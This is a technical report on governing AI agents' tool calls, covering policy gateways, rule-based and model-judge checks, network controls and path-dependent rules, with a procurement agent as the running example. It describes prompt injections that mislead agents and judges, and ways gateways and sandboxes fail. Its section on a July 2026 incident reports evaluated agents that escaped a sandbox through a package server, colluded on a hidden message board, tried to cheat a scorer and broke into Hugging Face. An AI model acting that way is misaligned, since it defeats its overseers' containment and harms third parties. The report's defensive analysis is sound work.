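AWS made Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The policy engine connects to a gateway, which then blocks any tool call that no policy permits. Administrators can write policies in Cedar, or describe them in English and have a model translate them. Automated checks then run on the result.

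According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these policies can read the caller's identity and the inputs of the tool call, but nothing else about the context. AWS stresses that the identity claims come from a signed token that the model cannot alter, whereas the model writes the inputs. A policy could refuse an order with a stated total above EUR 5,000, but it could not check the company's database for an approval.

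The company could write the IDs of approved vendors into the policy and update it whenever the list changes. Or it could use an interceptor, which is custom code that the gateway runs before or after a call, as HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains. The interceptor could query both databases and refuse the order, but part of the rule would then be in ordinary code, which Cedar's automated analysis does not cover.

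Google's semantic governance policies, which were still in preview in November 2026, let a company write its rules in plain English. A language model applies the rules without first translating them into a policy language. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, each proposed call must fit what the user asked for and comply with the company's rules, although the company can switch off the first check.

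Google's gateway intercepts the model's response, along with the conversation so far, before the response reaches the agent. If the verdict is "deny", the engine removes the tool call and inserts a message giving the reason. The company can substitute its own wording, which seems wise where the reason might reveal something confidential.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent whose one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The engine allows the agent to email the results to the controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts, the engine also blocks the deletion, because the user never asked for it.

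Google's documentation is somewhat inconsistent about how to enforce rules like the EUR 5,000 limit. One table assigns approval limits to ordinary access control, but the examples for semantic policies include a USD 75 limit on refunds. Ordinary access control seems the better choice, since comparing two numbers requires no judgement.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the gateway for MCP traffic in Cisco's Secure Access take a similar approach to AWS. Joshi and colleagues cite both as examples of an industry consensus that a deterministic layer outside the model should enforce policy when an agent acts. They also cite A2AS from the security company Wallarm. A2AS relies mainly on rules placed in the model's context, and its creators acknowledge that the model may misinterpret these rules or only partly follow them.

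### Fixed rules or a model judge

AWS and Google disagree about whether tool calls should be checked by fixed rules or by a model judge. Fixed rules are formal conditions that a program evaluates, while a model judge is a language model that reads the proposed call and the rules and decides whether the call complies.

Fixed rules give the same verdict every time they receive the same facts, so an auditor can rerun an old decision. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) did this for 2,975 tool calls from 1,134 recorded runs. A check after the fact and a simulated live check agreed on every call, and each took less than a millisecond. A model judge may give different verdicts on the same facts. In the announcement of the semantic policies, Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warned that verdicts "may vary" and recommended using the policies alongside other controls.

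A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes about its own rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written customer-service policies into fixed rules. The model translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. A gateway would apply this rule to every customer, whereas a person would notice the mistake. Without automatic checks for such defects, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline and 3 of the 5 for a retailer could never have worked.

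Judges are useful for enforcing rules that are hard to word exactly. The company might forbid the agent to reveal one supplier's prices to another. A filter that blocked every email containing a price would prevent ordinary negotiation, while a judge could recognise that "we have an offer about a tenth below yours" discloses a competitor's price. But a judge that reads the conversation also reads whatever an attacker has put there, so a prompt injection may deceive the judge as well as the agent.

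#### Measured errors and delays

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) compared 170 fixed rules against a DeepSeek-V3 judge on two sets of actions, such as shell commands and file operations. A combined version sent the judge every action the rules had not already blocked, then applied the stricter verdict. Each cell gives the result for 300 scenarios first and for another 630 second.

| Guard | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked | Median time |
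|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5.4% / 6.4% | 2.3% / 2.1% | 1.72 ms / 2.04 ms |
| Model judge | 2.3% / 1.7% | 7.5% / 3.2% | 1,345 ms / 1,271 ms |
| Both | 0.8% / 0.3% | 9.0% / 4.8% | 1,461 ms / 8.6 ms |

The last median is low because the rules alone blocked many of the 630 actions. When the system consulted the judge, it took about 1.6 seconds on average.

The design of the comparison favours the rules. Yang wrote them, built the benchmarks and corrected the rules before the reported run on the 630 scenarios. An early version with 22 rules gave the right verdict on only 44.3 per cent of the 300 scenarios. The judge had only a short prompt and no information about the environment, so it flagged routine work such as copying files to a test server. A company that wrote few rules, or gave its judge better information, might get the opposite result.

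Yu and colleagues compared fixed rules with a model judge on airline customer-service tasks. The rules reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent and took about 3 microseconds per decision. The 66.3 per cent figure falls to 36.8 per cent if one confirmation from the customer may cover several changes. The judge, which read the full conversation, made 347 model calls over 250 runs and increased the average run from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The agents' task success did not differ significantly, but when a smaller local model served as the judge, the agent solved only 16 per cent of tasks in all five attempts, half as many as with fixed rules.

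*Jev-Guard* (2026) tested a guard that checks actions against an editable tree of policies. The guard took 1.33 seconds to review a normal task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a separate model judge. Neither let through a violation of the rules under test, but agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the guard and 57 with the judge. The judge blocked less of the legitimate work in this test but more of it in Yang's, so neither approach is always stricter.

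A delay of one or two seconds does not matter for an order that may wait a day for a manager. But a judge as slow as Yang's would add about 22 minutes for an agent that makes a thousand calls.

#### Using both

A company can apply its fixed rules first and let the judge only add refusals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that improve themselves, follows the same principle and never lets a model's approval override a mechanical rejection. An attacker who deceives the judge then still cannot get an unapproved EUR 6,200 order past the gateway. The drawback is that refusals accumulate, and Yang's first test blocked 9 per cent of safe actions. In a pilot, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules were uncertain. This kept about 80 per cent of the reduction in missed dangers, with only about 30 per cent of the extra false alarms.

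For the procurement agent, the spending limit and the vendor list should be fixed rules, and a judge could review outgoing emails. Both the rules and the judge should first run without blocking anything. Google offers a "dry run" mode that records verdicts and lets every call proceed. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over old transcripts and found that one would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had gone well.

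### Progent and AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is one of two research systems from spring 2025 that established much of this design. It lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply before any bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or ask the model to reconsider. AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a popular agent framework, at three points: before an action, after its result and when the agent finishes.

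Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions in 25 categories and report that AgentSpec stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe executions, with a delay of milliseconds. By their published counts, AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 per cent. Excluding two categories, whose 58 programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw, raises the share to 91 per cent. Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs to be harmless. In a test with household robots, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

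These rules were written by hand from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not that it catches unexpected dangers. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote from a few examples caught 87 per cent of the risky code.

Progent addresses the problem that the right permissions depend on the task. An agent that summarises emails has no reason to send any, but an agent asked to reply to one does. For each task, a language model writes a short list of permitted tools and arguments, and a program blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list. A solver then determines whether the new list, P′, permits only calls that the old list, P, already permitted:

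A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If so, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, so a prompt injection that deceives the model cannot quietly add a permission.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in areas such as banking and travel and hides malicious instructions in the data. The attackers' success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In these tests, the researchers approved every proposed expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the lists in AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval.

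Progent did less well in a later test by Yu and colleagues, who ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks without an attack also fell, from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks occurred in two tasks that asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A list written from such a request cannot limit who receives the money. Yu and colleagues' own system stopped all sixteen attacks with a bank-wide rule about recipients, and with a smaller drop in success on ordinary tasks. However, they were testing a competitor and could reproduce only the automatic version of Progent.

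*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent ignores harmful text outputs, relies on error-prone handwritten policies for its strongest guarantees, and may loosen its limits after reading a malicious document. The solver addresses the last problem only if someone properly reviews any changes that loosen the limits.

Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as product descriptions that trick an agent into favouring one seller. This is a serious omission for a procurement agent.

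### When the facts are wrong or missing

A gateway can apply a correct rule to false information. Google Cloud's *Best practices* includes an example, meant to show the system working, in which a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. A user writes that a vice-president has approved a budget of USD 50,000, the judge finds this statement in the conversation, and the campaign goes ahead without anyone asking the vice-president. If the procurement agent worked this way, Marta could approve her own order by claiming that her manager had agreed.

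Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements. Their banking rule permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. It refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, it also allowed a payment prompted by the attacker's text, because the recipient was known and the rule didn't check whether the user wanted the payment. The company's vendor check has the same weakness, since an injected instruction to buy from an approved supplier would pass it.

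Facts can also be lost before they reach the engine. Google's engine cuts off a tool's description after 750 characters and logs the cut. If the warning that `renew_contract` commits the company for three years comes at the end of a long description, the judge may not receive it.

The engine and the purchasing system may also use different data. The gateway calculated EUR 5,203 from the unit price in the agent's call, but the purchasing system might charge the current catalogue price instead. Unless the gateway looks up the same price, or the purchasing system rejects an order whose total has changed, the company could place an order with a different total from the one it checked.

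### When one call contains many actions

When an agent uses a tool that runs code, the gateway receives a single call, `run_python`, with a whole program as its argument. The program could place twenty orders, and a rule for `submit_order` would not apply to any of them.

AgentSpec inspects a program's text before the program runs. One rule looks for programs that fetch a page from outside a list of trusted sites and also write the page's contents somewhere. Wang and colleagues call this a sufficient first safeguard and suggest that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

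Simple text searches are easy to evade because a program can assemble a forbidden command from harmless pieces. In Yang's first test, a list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 88.4 per cent of the dangerous actions. AgentTrust therefore undoes common disguises before it applies its rules. In the 630 scenarios, it missed 6.4 per cent of dangerous actions with this step and 15.7 per cent without it. Commands with several layers of disguise still got through.

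A more reliable solution is to run the code in a sandbox that has no passwords and can reach the company's systems only through the gateway. The program can still try to place twenty orders, but each one reaches the gateway as a separate call with its own supplier and total. This works only if network controls block every other route out of the sandbox.

### When the policy engine is down

If the gateway cannot get a verdict, it must either block the call (fail-closed) or let it through (fail-open). A fault in the policy engine stops purchasing if the gateway fails closed. If it fails open, orders continue unchecked, which gives an attacker a reason to overload the engine.

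Most of the systems described here, like the AgenticRei prototype, fail closed. AWS warns in its documentation that its gateway denies every tool call, even those a policy permits, if it lacks permission to evaluate policies. If AgentTrust cannot reach its judge, it sends the action to a person, which works only if there are enough people to review the backlog.

The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets `failOpen` to false. Because Google's engine checks the model's responses, an engine outage with this setting would probably stop the whole agent, not just its orders.

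Such a setting doesn't help if the gateway never consults the engine. In Google's system, an administrator lists the web addresses through which agents contact their models. If the company switches to a model at a different address without updating the list, the engine gives no verdict, and the calls presumably proceed unchecked. The engine also doesn't support streamed responses, which arrive a few words at a time. A gateway left in dry-run mode after a trial would keep recording verdicts without blocking anything.

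For the procurement agent, the choice can differ by tool. Catalogue searches could continue while the policy engine is down, because they don't commit the company to anything. Orders and emails to suppliers should wait, and employees need a way to place urgent orders themselves under the usual approval rules. Before deployment, the engineers should switch off the policy engine in a test system and submit an order for EUR 6,200 to check that it doesn't go through.

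## What network controls can enforce and what they cannot see

If code on the procurement agent's server places an order directly on a supplier's website, the tool gateway cannot check it. Network controls can stop such an order because they limit which connections any program can make, however it came to run. But they have much less information about each action than a gateway does.

### What each control can read

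Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet carries the numerical addresses of the sender and receiver, and usually a port number, which indicates the kind of service, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic. Most business software encrypts the contents, so a device between the sender and receiver can see where the data is going but cannot read it.

Segmentation needs only this outer information. A firewall between the agent's zone and the payroll zone checks each new connection against a list of rules. In microsegmentation, a zone may contain a single system. NIST says that even simple firewalls, which judge each packet on its own, can provide some features of microsegmentation, but calls them a very poor choice because they are costly to administer and slow to adapt.

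An egress allow list applies the same kind of check to outside destinations, at the edge of the company's network. Engineers prefer to list domain names rather than numerical addresses, because a supplier's cloud portal may change its address without notice and share it with unrelated websites.

Before a program connects to `portal.supplier.example`, it normally looks up the address on a name server. Name-resolution filtering uses a name server that answers only for names on the list. A program that already has the address can skip the lookup, so the firewall must also block direct connections and connections to other name servers.

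A forward proxy is a server that contacts outside sites on behalf of other computers. The firewall blocks every other way out, so a program has to give the proxy the name of the site to contact. The simplest proxy checks that name and then passes on encrypted data it cannot read.

Many proxies can also decrypt traffic. The proxy makes two encrypted connections, one to the agent's server and one to the site, and can read everything that passes between them. The agent's server accepts this because the company has configured it to trust certificates that the proxy issues. Decryption makes the proxy an attractive target, since passwords and prices pass through it in readable form. NIST tells organisations to consider the privacy risks of intercepting and logging traffic. Some programs accept only the site's own certificate and stop working behind such a proxy. Engineers usually exempt these programs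 from decryption, so the proxy cannot inspect the content of their traffic.

A service mesh controls connections between a company's own services. Each service gets a small proxy with a workload identity, such as one issued by SPIRE, and the proxies verify each other's identities before passing traffic. A rule can then permit calls from the tool gateway wherever it runs, rather than from a particular address. Because the proxies handle the encryption, they can usually read the requested operation too. Services outside the mesh lack these proxies and need other controls.

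| Control | What it can read | A rule it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation firewall | Addresses and ports | The agent's server cannot connect to payroll |
| Name-resolution filter | Names that programs look up | Programs get no address for an unlisted site |
| Forward proxy without decryption | The site's name and the amount of data | The agent can contact only approved suppliers' portals |
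| Forward proxy with decryption | Full requests and responses | The agent can download price lists but not upload files |
| Service mesh | The calling service's identity and usually the operation | Only the tool gateway can submit the agent's orders |

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* brings most of these controls into one design. It describes three approaches that a full solution would combine. One relies mainly on identity, another on microsegmentation, and the third on software that reconfigures the network for each approved connection. An enforcement point opens, monitors and closes connections between a user or program and a resource.

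NIST's definition of zero trust calls for a decision on each request, but its principles grant access per session and allow the check to have happened "sometime recently". A company could follow these principles and make only one network decision for a session with twenty orders, so the gateway has to check each order.

### The procurement rules as network rules

The requirement that the agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement translates well. Once someone has decided which systems those are, and leaving aside housekeeping such as name look-ups, the rules fit on a few lines:

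```
1  agent-server     ->  tool-gateway       port 443   allow
2  agent-server     ->  login-server       port 443   allow
3  agent-server     ->  web-proxy          port 8080  allow
4  agent-server     ->  anything           any port   deny
5  tool-gateway     ->  purchasing-system  port 443   allow
6  staff-computers  ->  purchasing-system  port 443   allow
7  anything         ->  purchasing-system  any port   deny
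```

The firewall applies the first line that matches. The agent's server has no direct route to the purchasing system, so even a program on that server with a stolen purchasing password would have to go through the gateway. Line 6 lets employees place orders themselves. The web proxy has its own list, with the approved suppliers' portals and the language model provider's address.

The approval rule is different. Suppose the agent submits one order for EUR 4,900 and another, without approval, for EUR 6,200. For the firewall, each is an encrypted connection from the tool gateway to the purchasing system on port 443. Its verdict depends only on these facts:

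verdict = f(source, destination, port)

The two orders have the same source, destination and port, so any set of firewall rules will either allow both or block both. The policy requires treating them differently, so firewall rules can't enforce the limit. Checking the amount of data doesn't help either, because "4900" and "6200" are the same length.

A decrypting proxy could read the total. Engineers could program it to find the amount in each order, look up approvals and hold the request, which would make it a tool gateway. It would be harder to build than a gateway for MCP calls, because every supplier's website has its own format for orders. But if the agent has to order through those websites with a browser, the proxy may be the only place to check the order. A cruder rule that blocks all uploads would often break the catalogue search as well.

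The company's other requirements for the agent fare differently:

| Requirement | Network version | What the network cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | The proxy permits only approved vendors' portals | Orders by email, and individual sellers on a shared marketplace |
| Purchases above EUR 5,000 need approval | None | The amount and the approval |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs | The allow list above | What the agent does inside each system |
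| Supplier ranking should be fair | None | The ranking and the reasons for it |
| Every change must be attributable and replayable | A log of connections, with times and amounts of data | The person, the task and the contents |

Network controls cannot fully enforce even the access requirement. When a tool runs on the model provider's servers, as Anthropic's web search does, the company's network carries only the agent's conversation with the provider, so the allow list has no effect on which websites the tool visits.

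### One address for many accounts

Suppose the company stores its contracts in a cloud storage service at `files.cloud.example` and puts that name on the agent's allow list. Anyone can open an account with the same service. If a prompt injection causes the agent to copy the contracts to an outsider's account, the connection has the same name, address and port as one that saves a file in the company's own folder, so the firewall and the non-decrypting proxy let both through.

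Email services, shared spreadsheets and sites for publishing code have the same problem. An allow list identifies the organisation that runs a server, but the company's rule is about who controls the account. Withholding passwords for outside accounts from the agent doesn't solve this, because an attacker can include one in the injected text.

Some cloud providers let a company limit which accounts its users can sign in to. The company's proxy adds a header listing the permitted accounts to each request, and the provider refuses sign-ins to any others. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to add the header, and the feature may not cover files that people can exchange without signing in. NIST observes that many such cloud services don't let customers install their own security components, which leaves the user's identity as the main basis for a rule.

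For the procurement agent, it is simpler to keep the storage service off the allow list and let the agent save files through a gateway tool that writes only to the company's account. The model provider has to stay on the list because the agent cannot work without it. Since the provider has many other customers, the agent could send data to a stranger's account there. The company could prevent this by running the model connection through a gateway that adds the company's own key and removes any other.

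### Traffic that never reaches the gateway

Network controls can block actions that the engineers who wrote the rules didn't foresee. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email. If the firewall lets only the company's mail server send mail to the outside, the function fails. The same rule covers a built-in tool that nobody knew about, or a tool server that a developer connected directly for a quick test.

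Refused connections are also good evidence. An employee's computer contacts hundreds of sites a day, few of which matter to a security team. The procurement agent's server is allowed only a short list of destinations and does not need to contact payroll, so one refused attempt is worth investigating. NIST recommends collecting addresses and other metadata and analysing them for signs of an attack, even where it expects that most traffic may be unreadable.

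These benefits depend on the agent being unable to change the rules. A firewall program on the agent's own server offers little protection if code on that server can gain administrator rights and switch the firewall off. In the cloud, anyone with the right credential can change network rules by sending a request. The company should therefore enforce the rules outside the agent's machine and give the agent no credential that can alter them. NIST wants every change to the components that decide on access logged so that auditors can review it.

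Companies also increasingly use agents to administer networks, which gives attackers another way to change the rules. NIST warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick such an agent into granting access, and that software often faces weaker login checks than a human administrator. For example, the procurement agent might find a new supplier and ask the network agent to add the supplier's website to the allow list. That request is reasonable and may be routine, so a malicious one like it could go unnoticed. A person in procurement should confirm that the supplier is real before anybody changes the list.

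Allow lists also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an incomplete or outdated list may give agents more access than intended. If an approved supplier goes out of business and lets its domain name lapse, somebody else can register it, and the proxy will still allow agents to connect. Removing old entries is tedious and has no visible reward, so organizations need to assign someone to do it and set a date for it.

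These controls work less well when the agent runs on Marta's laptop, because a firewall elsewhere on the network usually cannot distinguish the agent's traffic from her browser's. A list of allowed sites short enough to restrict the agent would also stop Marta from doing her job, so strict network rules require running the agent on a separate machine or in a sandbox.

### From intent to device configuration

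Somebody has to convert the seven lines above into commands for each device, because no firewall accepts them as written, and a company may have firewalls from two manufacturers, a cloud network and some old switches. Researchers have worked for decades on this problem, called policy refinement, which means deriving detailed rules from general ones step by step. In policy-based network management, an operator writes a rule with a triggering event, a condition and an action, and a central system converts it into commands for each type of device.

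Intent-based networking starts one level higher. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as the goals a network should meet and the outcomes it should deliver, without instructions on how to achieve them. One of its examples is to keep traffic that originates in one region out of a second region unless its destination is there. The paper classifies a rule that denies traffic to one block of addresses unless it comes from another block as a firewall rule, not intent. By that standard, none of the seven lines is intent, but "the agent can reach what it needs for procurement and nothing else" might be.

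They describe the statement of intent as "one touch but not one shot", meaning the system should ask the operator about anything left vague before it acts. For the procurement agent, it might ask whether the contract archive counts as necessary. They also describe intent drift, in which a network meets its goal at first but gradually stops doing so. For example, if the company moves payroll to a new address and a firewall rule still blocks the old one, the agent can reach payroll even though every device is working as configured. An intent-based system is supposed to keep comparing the network's behaviour with the original goal and correct any differences.

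Clemm and colleagues use "users" to mean network operators, however, and their examples of intent concern traffic, service levels and equipment. The EUR 5,000 rule is at a higher level than these. Even a perfect intent-based system could not compile it into device settings, because network devices have no setting that corresponds to an approval. Their document records a research group's consensus and is not an internet standard.

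A 2004 study by Avishai Wool found that many companies' firewall rules were badly written, with more errors in the more complicated sets. Wool's larger 2010 study, which covered firewalls from two manufacturers, confirmed both findings. Unlike the first study, it found no sign that newer versions of the firewall software had fewer errors. These results are too old to establish today's error rates, but they are a reason to keep an agent's firewall rules few and simple.

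#### Language models as network engineers

Results from recent tests of language models vary widely, partly because the tasks differ so much. In *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025), a system with a general-purpose model achieved the configuration goal in 64 per cent of cases, and a small fine-tuned model did better. Some of the other configurations were only partly correct because the model identified the goal but carried out only some of the necessary steps.

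In *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation*, Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues (2026) asked five models to turn structured descriptions of desired settings into commands for Cisco, Arista and Huawei devices. They used five small tasks, such as assigning a port to a network zone, and repeated each combination of model, task and vendor ten times. Of the 750 runs, 655 (87.3 per cent) produced a correct configuration. Most of the others failed for technical reasons, including an outage at one model's provider. Among the 667 runs with a valid verdict, 98.2 per cent were correct.

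The higher figure leaves out 16 runs in which DeepSeek's model produced unusable output for Huawei devices. Counting these as failures lowers it to 95.9 per cent. The models succeeded in 93.6 per cent of runs for Cisco and 76.0 per cent for Huawei, but only 11 of the 60 unsuccessful Huawei runs contained a wrong configuration. The rest were technical failures, some of them in the judging. Three smaller language models judged the configurations by reading the commands, so the experiment doesn't show how real devices would have behaved.

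Eleven of the experiment's 12 wrong configurations left something out. When a configuration connects systems, people tend to notice an omission because something stops working. A missing "deny" line in a firewall doesn't stop anything from working, so it is easier to miss.

*An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (Politis, 2026) tested free chatbots on a simulated network of six Cisco routers. Each chatbot got one request and a diagram, with no chance to correct mistakes. ChatGPT's commands gave every router all the routes it needed. With Gemini's commands, four routers were each missing four of their six routes, and with those from Mistral's Le Chat, all six routers were missing five. Because the study used one network and one attempt per chatbot, its results are more an illustration than a ranking.

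Politis scored each router by the share of required routes that it had learned:

J = |routes learned| / |routes required|

The formula assumes that the model adds no routes beyond the required ones. That is reasonable when testing whether the network works, but a security test has to check for connections that should not exist. A configuration that linked the agent's server to payroll as well as purchasing could get full marks. Politis plans to test access rules and firewalls next.

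*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) proposes using a language model to extract the parties and the permitted traffic from a sentence such as "allow HR to access the payroll SaaS over HTTPS", and other software to produce the commands for the chosen manufacturer's firewall. A further check looks for dangerous results, including rules that permit traffic from anywhere to anywhere. This check would catch gross errors but not a narrow rule for the wrong server.

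A model may also write a correct rule but put it in the wrong place. If an engineer asks it to "block the agent from the finance zone", and the purchasing system is in that zone, the result depends on whether the new rule goes above or below the one that permits purchasing. The request doesn't specify which, and an engineer who knew the company would probably ask if given the same request. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) argues that such systems have to establish what the operator meant.

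*NetAgentBench* (2026), *NetConfArena* (2026) and *ANI-Gamut* (2026) test agents that change a network, look at the result and try again, rather than single answers. *ANI-Gamut* keeps the task, network and model the same and varies only the interface through which the agent makes changes, to show how the interface affects safety and recovery from mistakes. It also criticises earlier benchmarks for using networks with few existing settings. Existing settings matter for firewalls because a new rule has to fit in with all the old ones.

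All the models in the tests with published figures here have since been succeeded by newer ones, so today's error rates may well be lower. Whoever writes the configuration, a company can check it with tools that calculate which connections the rules permit, much as Cedar's solver does for policies. These tools cannot find software flaws in the systems that the rules let the agent contact.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

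In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a flaw of this kind to escape an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software and had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

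Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI controlled the sandbox's network connections separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI assumed in its design that agents without internet access could not get it and that outbound traffic would go only where the company allowed. The agents were also supposed to work apart from one another. However, they could install software packages from an internal server, which fetched them from the internet so that the sandboxes would not have to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

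The agents used the package server in two unintended ways. They left messages for each other on it, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in its software to reach the internet. One agent did this after the outbound controls blocked its attempt to connect directly. The controls had worked as configured, but they permitted connections to the package server, which had its own internet access.

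*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks, many of which were impossible to solve properly.

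Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine OpenAI's planned improvements or its account of the earlier incidents.

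#### Warnings before the attack

There had been several signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the package server, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator access to the server. It took the server offline, fixed the known flaw, revoked the agents' shared credentials and rebuilt the system.

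Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI had repaired the software but left the route in place. The attack on Hugging Face reached its production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and it connected the two events on 20 July. OpenAI removed the package server from the environment only after that.

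#### What a containment test should cover

OpenAI's environment would have passed a test that tries to open a direct connection to the internet. Such a test covers only the systems that the agent is allowed to contact. An agent that takes over one of those systems can also reach any system that it is allowed to contact, and so on along the chain. OpenAI's report likewise describes shared services as possible indirect routes out.

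For the procurement agent, N(agent) consists of the tool gateway, the login server and the web proxy. The gateway can contact the purchasing system, the contract archive and the mail server, so an attacker who controlled it would control nearly everything the company wanted to protect. A useful test therefore gives testers control of each permitted system in turn and records what they can reach from there. The test may show that the gateway has a general internet connection once opened for software updates. If the agent's sandbox installs packages from an internal server, the company could prepare the packages in advance and remove the sandbox's connection to that server.

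OpenAI now describes two layers of network restrictions for high-risk work, one around each sandbox and one around the whole group of machines. It also says it is preventing sandboxes and the services they use from changing their own network boundaries. Separate layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Two firewalls that load the same list will share any mistake in it, and an attacker with one administrator's password may be able to change both.

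The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI's report notes that security gaps often result from several changes over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security. OpenAI is developing automated tests in which its own models keep trying to break through the boundaries. This is more than most companies need for a purchasing agent, but they could repeat a short set of connection tests after every network change. They could also repeat the fuller test when they switch to a more capable model, which may be able to escape a sandbox that contained the previous one.

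It is uncertain how far the case applies to ordinary business agents. OpenAI's agents were assigned to attack software, and they had lots of time and fewer safeguards than the company's products. In OpenAI's later experiments, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A procurement agent has less reason to look for flaws, although a prompt injection could instruct it to. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar sandbox escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

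The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the people who received it judged that the run could continue. A company testing its containment can also test how staff respond to alerts by triggering a forbidden connection without warning those on duty. The test succeeds if the firewall refuses the connection, the alert reaches someone with the authority to stop the agent, and that person stops it.

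## Rules that depend on earlier actions across several tools

On Monday, the procurement agent orders monitors for EUR 1,900 from one vendor, then places two more orders for the same amount on Tuesday and Wednesday. The gateway checks each order separately against the EUR 5,000 limit and allows it, so the company spends EUR 5,700 without anyone's approval. A week later, the agent opens a confidential contract with one supplier and then emails a competing supplier, as its permissions allow, revealing a price from that contract.

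A check on a single tool call can't catch either problem. An offer of EUR 410 per monitor looks the same whether the agent chose the figure itself or copied it from a contract. The gateway needs to keep a record of earlier steps and apply rules that refer to that record.

### Scoring an action against its path

In their March 2026 paper, Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes four inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1:

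p = π(A, P, s*, Σ)

A is the agent, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is the execution path so far, s* is the agent's proposed next action, and Σ is a shared state with facts about all the organisation's agents. The result p is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result.

An ordinary permission is a simple case that uses only the agent and the type of action and returns 0 or 1. The procurement agent's rules need more:

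| Rule | What the check needs besides the proposed action |
|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | The vendor list |
| No outside email after reading a confidential contract | This task's path |
| No more than EUR 5,000 to one vendor without approval | Orders from all tasks and all agents |
| No negotiating with one supplier after reading a competitor's contract | Everything the agent has read, including through other agents |

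Some policies return values between 0 and 1. One of the paper's examples divides the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has touched so far by the maximum level on the scale. If the contract is level 3 on a scale that ends at 5, every later email to an outsider scores 0.6, even one that only thanks a supplier for a quote. The engine can keep a few running values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether anyone has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

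The engine then combines the scores of all the policies:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Three policies with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.352. Depending on the company's thresholds, the engine lets the action pass, pauses the task for a hint or an approval, or blocks the action and ends the task. With an approval threshold of 0.3, this action would need a person's approval even though no single score is above 0.2.

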